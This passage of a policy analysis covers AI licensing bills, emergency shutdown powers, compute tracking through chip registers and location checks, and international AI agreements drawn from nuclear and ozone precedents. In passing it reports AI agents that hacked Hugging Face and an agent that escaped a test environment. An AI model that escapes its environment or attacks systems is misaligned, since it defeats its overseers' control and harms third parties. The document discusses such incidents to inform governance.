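Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme, but the SAFE AI Act might constrain developers more because its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as a minimum that states could exceed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft in September would have done so while also creating a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

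The bills' timetables matter as much as the powers they grant. If five developers each released two major models a year, they would release 15 during the 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its three main sets of rules, which was faster but left little time to test them.

That version also shows how Congress could limit an emergency power. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on the same grounds by any other means, including the export controls they used in June. Violating an order would bring fines of up to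 $10 million per violation per day. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would remove most of the gain from defying the order.

Governments could adopt emergency shutdown powers without first creating a licensing system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown and would require developers to keep the ability to carry one out, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies could rehearse a shutdown with the government now by shutting down a test copy of a model and timing how long it takes.

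### Capture, abuse, delay and open models

Large developers may come to favor a license that keeps others out. Just Security notes that the June order has agencies design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Companies can also try to weaken the law itself. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

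Exempting small developers would reduce the first danger, and using government testers would reduce companies' influence over the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market because there are only about five frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would also start with government assessors and add approved private ones later. Both plans depend on government staff, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the 2026 testing process, had lost a third of its workforce by June.

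Political abuse is the most serious objection, because the officials who judge a model's safety can also punish its maker. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or approving one company's model while blocking a competitor's. Anthropic's case gives this concern some basis. Before the June action, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the officials denied that the dispute influenced the export controls.

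Disclosure and court review would help only if the court acts quickly. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and an ordinary lawsuit can take much longer to decide. A licensing law should therefore set deadlines for judges as well as the agency. Even then, a government determined to harm a company might find another method, so an appeal would not be complete protection.

Businesses worry more about delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the June order, says the cut from 90 days to 30 is probably good, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. Thirty days may be tolerable if the review runs alongside the developer's own final tests, but queues could make the wait much longer. A single team that spends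 30 days on each model could review ten in 300 days, but if two developers submitted models in the same week, the second would wait about 60 days for an answer.

National licensing can only partly control open-weight models. An American regulator could require approval before a domestic developer publishes its weights, but it could not make foreign developers such as Moonshot or Alibaba apply. It could restrict American companies from hosting those developers' models, but copies would still circulate elsewhere. If a comparable open model appears six months after a refusal, the refusal has delayed access by at most six months. That delay may still be useful for cyber risks, since defenders can use the time to repair software, but it is much less useful for a danger that nobody can fix in the meantime.

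### What to try before a licensing law

A government can pilot a domestic license, but the idea faces high resistance. The best trial would be a shadow license for cyber risk, covering the developers that already give the government early access. Officials would publish the threshold, seal each decision within 30 days, and later release the number, length and outcomes of the reviews. An independent panel would hear appeals against shadow refusals.

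Congress could agree in advance to consider a binding license if, after 20 decisions, the agency would have refused at least half of the models that proved seriously flawed and no more than a tenth of the sound ones. The agency in the earlier example would pass, because it would have refused three of the five flawed models and one of the 15 sound ones. An agency that failed would need better tests or staff before it received the power to stop a release.

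Drafting the binding law should not wait for these results. In June 2026, officials who feared a model's abilities used the power most readily available to them, and they would probably do so again. A statute with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal would give them a better power to use. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the agency could use the 18-month delay to make shadow decisions on new models.

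## Compute tracking

A licensing agency usually learns about a training run from the developer's report. Compute tracking would give officials a second source, because the chips and electricity a large run needs are easier to find than a computer file.

Compute tracking covers five mechanisms: a register of chip sales, checks on a chip's location, reports on large data centers, identity checks on cloud customers, and verification of what a cluster of chips is computing. A government could pilot the first four, at least in part, but could only rehearse the last.

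### How each mechanism works

A register of chip sales resembles a vehicle register. The maker records each chip's serial number and buyer, and later owners report when they resell, move or scrap it. First sales are easy to record because very few companies make advanced AI chips, but resales are much harder. If owners resell a tenth of the two million chips on a register and fail to report half of those resales, the register lists the wrong owner for 100,000 chips.

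Even a correct register entry may reveal little about a shell company. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the diversion inquiry, was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes questions about whether it was a front for the Chinese government. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025 that included possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). A register would have identified Megaspeed as the buyer, but officials would still have had to visit the company.

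A location check uses signal travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 km to the possible distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

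The operator can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in the wrong country or that the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not one data center from its neighbor, and the method does not show who is using the chip.

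Data center reports cover the site rather than the individual chip. The owner tells the government where the building is, how many chips it holds and how much power it can draw. Officials can compare this information with electricity records and satellite images. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

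A company can rent chips abroad without moving any across a border, so cloud providers need to check who each customer is and who owns it, much as a bank does before opening an account. Small customers could be exempt, since nobody can train a frontier model on a handful of chips.

Workload verification is the most ambitious of the five. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes one design. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a record of its code and data. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a few chips and has the corresponding short stretch of training repeated on computers both sides trust. If the results match, the developer's record is probably accurate.

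### How small an untracked share is enough

Many American proposals and laws apply above 10²⁶ training operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the arithmetic usual for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed to finish in that time is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

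Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that the four largest American cloud companies had bought 1.3 million H100-generation chips in 2024. If other buyers brought the total to two million, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 1.6% of that year's sales, or 32,000 chips. A scheme that tracked 98% of the chips would leave 40,000 untracked, more than enough for such a run.

Smugglers may already have moved several times that many. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is 7% of the assumed sales and enough for four such runs at once. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to finish one run in about nine and a half months.

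| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Share of two million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 1.6% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 16% |

Untracked chips have to work together to complete a large training run, and smuggled chips may be scattered among dozens of buyers. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would draw roughly 45 megawatts with its cooling, about as much as 37,000 American homes, and an electricity company would notice a customer of that size. Data center reports could therefore reveal clusters that a chip register missed, if officials set the reporting threshold low enough. The threshold in Biden's order corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so a cluster a third of that size could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months without crossing it.

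How much coverage a government needs depends on why it is tracking compute. Partial coverage helps if the goal is to slow a rival. For example, halving a flow of 140,000 smuggled chips would keep out 70,000, enough for two large training runs. But to establish that nobody anywhere is conducting a forbidden run, tracking has to cover every cluster.

Sampling lets inspectors check a large stock of registered chips by examining only a few. Suppose a forbidden run uses 32,000 of two million registered chips, and inspectors examine 200 registered chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one from the run is 1 − 0.984²⁰⁰, or about 96%. If the run uses only unregistered chips, the chance is zero, however many registered chips they examine.

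### What a trial of each could measure

A location check is the best candidate for a pilot. Officials could enroll 3,000 chips at known sites for three months and secretly send 200 of them to the wrong country. In a hypothetical result, if the check flagged 190 of the moved chips and 28 of the other 2,800, it would have caught 95% of the moved chips and raised false alarms on 1% of the rest.

Those two rates can be used to estimate how much work a national scheme would create. If 140,000 of two million chips were smuggled, the check would flag 133,000 smuggled chips and 18,600 legitimate ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. If only 10,000 were smuggled, it would flag 9,500 smuggled chips and 19,900 legitimate ones, so about two in three flags would be wrong. Repeating the check at quiet hours would remove some of the false alarms. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from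 the internet, so the scheme has to count a failure to respond as a failed check. The trial should therefore measure how often legitimate chips fail to respond because they are broken or switched off.

Testers could pilot identity checks by posing as shell companies, trying to rent a large cluster from each participating provider, and counting how many providers find the real owner. The main worry is that a rejected customer can go to a provider outside the trial, so the testers should approach those providers too.

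| Mechanism | What a limited trial could measure | Class | Political resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sales | Share of chips that inspectors find with the listed owner | Pilot, if it includes resales | Low for first sales, higher for resales |
| Location check | Missed chips and false alarms | Pilot | Moderate and falling |
| Data center reports | Agreement with power records and site visits | Pilot | Low abroad under export rules, higher at home |
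| Identity checks | Share of decoy customers that providers detect | Pilot, with high leakage | Moderate |
| Workload verification | Whether inspectors find a hidden job, and which secrets they learn | Rehearsal | High |

The resistance ratings are judgments. Workload verification has the highest rating because developers would have to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets, and because a worldwide version would need the consent of rival governments. Inspectors could still rehearse it at one data center. The operator would run ordinary work on most of the chips and a forbidden job on a few, and the inspectors would try to find the forbidden job without knowing which chips were running it. Success would show that the procedure works on a cluster the inspectors can enter.

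### Rules and software in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center providing significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Perkins Coie, another law firm, equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the limit is about 760 such chips.

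The limit is strict, since 760 H100s would need about ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Data centers that pool their work count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites. The weak point is the word "knowledge", because a shell company is meant to keep the supplier from knowing. Data centers already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

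*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. If officials kept those reports in a common format and checked a sample on site, they would have the beginnings of a register.

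An older scheme offers a model for voluntary reporting. In 2024, BIS began offering data centers faster access to chips if they passed a review, which could require details about their customers and security (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This gave companies a commercial reason to accept the extra reporting.

Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, is one of three chip bills that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation, for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval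 needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet passed this one as of 4 December.

In the bill, "location check" can mean a facility inspection, a company attestation or a timed signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. An operator who knows the audit date can move or borrow chips beforehand, so random or short-notice visits would be much more informative.

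The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also extended the deadline for officials to impose the requirement from 180 days to a year. The Senate's version kept the 180-day deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, and added a one-year study of further measures, including workload verification. The Commerce Secretary could then require some of those measures within two years, and would review the requirements yearly for three years. This sequence is close to a pilot, but the location rule would apply from the start to every exported chip the bill covers.

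Chip makers have moved faster than Congress. In December 2025 Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software, which was at first optional for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US.

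The software covers more than 100,000 chips, making it the closest thing to a large-scale field trial of location checks. But Voltgrid News notes that the number comes from Nvidia and that no outsider has checked it. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a provider that refuses. The number of chips covered also doesn't measure how much smuggling the software misses or how often it raises false alarms. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

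### Back doors, privacy and cost

Nvidia long argued that remote controls would make its chips less safe. In August 2025 it said they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find them too, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly argues against the Chip Security Act, warning that built-in location verification would create new vulnerabilities.

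The objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. For a location check, a chip can sign a number and send it back without letting the server stop the chip's work. Code that answers outside requests can still contain a flaw, so a pilot should pay independent researchers to attack it. On-site inventories avoid the problem altogether, but they require more inspectors.

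Privacy depends on how much the software collects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server data as well as signal delay, and the tool also lets customers monitor their chips' performance. A cloud customer might reasonably worry that this data reveals something about its business. A location check alone needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, and a law could forbid collecting more for that purpose. Workload verification has to collect more because its purpose is to learn what the customer is doing.

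The industry has also questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia now gives the software away (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Following up thousands of flags will probably cost more than generating them, and a pilot could measure that cost too.

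### Old chips and cheaper training

Tracking that begins with new chips misses the ones already in use. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed replies, which Nvidia reportedly supports only for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Huang said in October 2025 that the company had sold about four million chips of the H100's generation, enough for 125 clusters of 32,000. Inspectors can count the older chips in large, known data centers, and the rest will gradually fail or become too slow to compete. Coverage would therefore improve every year but would take a long time to become nearly complete.

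Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. A developer could then train a model with that ability in 90 days on 4,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the assumed yearly sales.

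A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, even as cheaper computing brings more ordinary developers above it. Legislators can lower the threshold every year, but each reduction captures more harmless work and requires more complete tracking. They can also supplement the threshold with tests of what models can do, but these tests require access to the models.

Supporters reply that the most capable models still need a lot of computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Tracking can therefore delay a rival at the frontier while that gap lasts. It protects much less against an ability that someone has already demonstrated, because others can usually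 reproduce it later with fewer chips.

### How far existing export law reaches

Officials can use export law to avoid most of the obstacles in Congress. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Smugglers and Chinese companies lose the most from the rule, and neither group has a vote or a veto in Washington.

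Officials can loosen controls by the same route. In January 2025 BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* describes another reversal, in which officials replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. A tracking scheme that depends on one administration's rules might not last long enough to cover most chips, which is a good reason to put it in a statute.

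Getting a statute was harder, and a scandal may have helped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defense bill. According to Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Singapore's authorities had earlier found insufficient evidence that the executive committed a crime. The BIS rule, Nvidia's software requirement and Scott's approval all followed within three weeks of the resignation.

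But the proposals were well advanced by then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act in March, and Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) shows that all three chip bills were already expected in July to be part of the Senate's defense bill. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the remote-access rule while officials were still preparing it. The scandal probably sped up the last steps and made it harder for Nvidia to object. It caused no mass harm, and nothing in the record suggests that location checks needed a catastrophe to move forward.

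Export law, however, covers only chips that leave the US or change hands abroad, so it gives officials little basis for asking an American developer what it is computing domestically. Domestic reports and workload checks would need new legislation. Support for tracking China's chips may not extend to these measures, because the companies they affect have lobbyists and employ voters.

BIS could start a location pilot with the chips that Fleet Intelligence already covers, if Nvidia agreed to let outsiders move some of them and publish the error rates. The one-year study in the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act could include the rehearsal of workload verification. Any treaty that relied on such checks would need inspectors who had already practiced them.

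## International agencies and agreed limits on AI development

Inspectors can check a limit on AI training only if governments let them in, and the limit will hold only if developers who break it face a penalty. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" often want one agency to arrange both inspection and penalties. Such an agency could handle scientific assessment, shared testing, standards, inspection and enforcement, and these functions are worth considering separately. Governments already cooperate on a small scale to assess AI, test models and write standards, but no international body yet inspects frontier developers or can penalize them.

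### What governments already do together

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without waiting for a disaster. Its 40 members serve as individual experts. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting scheduled for Geneva. The panel's report described the same evidence dilemma that makes pilots attractive to policymakers.

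On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also issued a brief in response to that summer's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the main finding, that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

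The UN's scientific panel on AI only advises governments, and its members have to agree on what they publish. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the consensus definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report leaves out the people who build and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. Even so, the panel costs little, and a government can use its work whether or not other governments do.

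National institutes have gone further and tested models together. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes began by running the same tests on one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how differences in method affected the results. Another exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to check whether models' safeguards worked as well outside English, and a third tested AI agents. Each institute improves its own methods through these exercises, even if no other country joins.

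International AI standards are voluntary so far. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. A company can adopt it alone and pay an auditor to certify its compliance. But the standard does not specify which models are too dangerous to train.

| Function | What exists in late 2026 | What a few participants can achieve | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
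| Scientific assessment | UN panel | Findings that any government can use | Pilot |
| Shared testing | Joint exercises by national institutes | Better tests for the members | Pilot |
| Standards | Voluntary management standards | Better practice at each company that adopts them | Pilot |
| Inspection | Outside evaluators at some companies, but no international inspectors | Evidence on whether inspectors can verify a claim | Rehearsal |
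| Enforcement | Nothing international | Practice in judging a violation, but little deterrence | Rehearsal |

### How nuclear agreements grew out of earlier trials

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, caused no immediate deaths, and led to no treaty. But American utilities realized that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each member's plants. INPO shares its ratings privately with the companies' chief executives, so the manager of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

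The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the fallout spread across Europe. In response, plant operators from around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. They modelled it on INPO, which Americans had set up after an earlier, less severe accident and had been running for nearly a decade.

Governments also had a starting point, because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbors, and workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. IAEA staff then drafted two treaties based on the guidelines. Government experts negotiated for four weeks that summer, and IAEA members adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires countries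 to report an accident that could affect their neighbors, and the other sets out how to request and provide help.

The guidelines had failed as a voluntary rule, but they saved time when governments wanted a binding one. Governments took much longer to agree on reactor safety itself, adopting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. The convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and gives no international inspector the power to close a dangerous reactor.

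Nuclear weapons inspections were piloted more deliberately. In 1962 the United States let the IAEA practice its inspection methods on four American reactors. This gave inspectors experience at real sites, though it could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since the United States already had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons program from them, and in 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information.

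The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced much less international law. Six months later, IAEA members endorsed a voluntary action plan. Switzerland proposed adding stricter safety duties to the 1994 convention, but in 2015 the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration. One reason may be that treaties on notification and assistance already existed, so Fukushima exposed fewer obvious gaps in the law.

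### Ozone and pandemics

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

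The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It was modest at first, requiring industrial countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to phase those chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

Three provisions made a modest start workable. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no government had to act alone. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which reduced leakage. They could also tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty.

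Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without complete proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole or full support from industry, although people often credit its success to proven science and ready substitutes. The strongest evidence came in March 1988, six months after the signing. DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the idea of some international limit in 1986, but did not announce until that month that it would stop making CFCs. By then the US Senate had approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. The later evidence and industry support helped governments strengthen the agreement.

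The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect model for AI. Even partial cuts in CFC production help in proportion to their size, but a limit on AI capabilities may do almost nothing if one capable developer ignores it.

Covid-19 caused far more harm than the other events here, but it led to a treaty more slowly than Chernobyl or the ozone hole did. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate one in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, without the United States. The agreement gives the WHO no power to impose health measures on a country. Members also left the most contested question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, to an annex that they had to adopt before any country could sign the agreement.

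An earlier outbreak, SARS, had moved negotiators faster because they were already revising the international health regulations. WHO members had asked for the revision in 1995, but the work went slowly until SARS spread through Asia and to Canada in 2003. They adopted binding regulations in 2005.

### Five conditions and a very small sample

The cases suggest that five conditions help a disaster produce an international agreement: an existing institution with the right experts, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, shared interests among the main governments, and a solution that is ready to use. The ratings in the table are judgments.

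| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully at first | Yes | Increasingly | Partly | Limits within about two years, later tightened |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
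| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty after more than three years, without the US |

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. Someone looking back at these events could probably find other conditions that fit as well.

An institution existed in all five cases, whatever the result, so the first column cannot show that having one makes a difference. Better evidence comes from the detailed history of 1986, when IAEA staff had drafts, legal skills and working relationships with both Cold War blocs. "Aligned politics" has a different weakness, since an observer may decide that interests were aligned only after seeing that governments signed.

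People also picked these cases because they are often discussed, and all of them begin with a disaster or an alarming discovery. They therefore cannot show whether a disaster was necessary, but several important treaties suggest that it was not.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, after their scientists had worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets the signatories inspect each other's stations. The scientific program was rather like a pilot, because it showed that rivals could cooperate there before they settled the legal questions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, likewise grew out of a non-binding UN declaration of 1963.

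Cold War fears helped both treaties, and neither required governments to give up much that they were already doing. AI is a harder case because companies already earn large revenues from the technology that a treaty would restrict. A treaty without inspections can also fail to restrain its members. Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons program, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

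The Hugging Face hack met some of the five conditions. Investigators could trace the attack to OpenAI's agents, but it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. No international AI body had an inspection staff or a draft treaty. In late September the American and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, though this does not prove that the hack caused it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

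The new channel resembles the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, and it can help even if it has only two members. The governments could pilot it now by sending each other practice reports and timing the replies. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline still exchange test messages every hour. The practice reports should include some borderline cases, since the channel will be little use if the two sides disagree about what counts as an incident.

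### Why restraint by one party gains little

A government loses much less by reporting an incident than by giving up a lead. To see why an agreed limit is harder, suppose A and B are the only two frontier developers, and each can either hold back or race. The numbers are invented. Each developer would lose 100 points in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does and 2% if neither does. A developer that races alone also gains 3 points from its lead, and the other loses 3.

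| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −12, B: −6 |
| **A races** | A: −6, B: −12 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B races, A does better by racing too, because holding back would reduce its expected loss from a disaster by only 1 point while giving up 3 points of competitive position. If B holds back, A does better by holding back, since it loses 2 points rather than 6. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

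In this version, the parties mainly need confidence in each other. A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. Confidence is harder to build in a larger group. If A had four rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four would is only about 66%.

If the lead from racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 3, a developer whose rival held back would score 0 by racing and −2 by holding back. It would then race whatever it expected the rival to do. With these figures, this happens whenever the lead is worth more than 7 points. Inspection alone would no longer be enough, because a developer would want to break the agreement even if it knew its rival was complying. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points to make compliance worthwhile.

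Much of the disagreement about limits is over how much a country would gain by leading in AI. People who think that an AI disaster would hurt everyone, and that a short lead is worth little by comparison, tend to emphasize trust and verification. Those who think the leading country could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals expect cheating, and want either strong penalties or no agreement.

### Proposals to slow down or stop

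On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". The Decoder reported that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

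OpenAI's case for shared rules matches the payoff table. The company said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the present text, since a limit without a number cannot constrain anyone. The principle could still be useful if developers agreed on a number and on who would check compliance.

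Pachocki suggests using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives three successive words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

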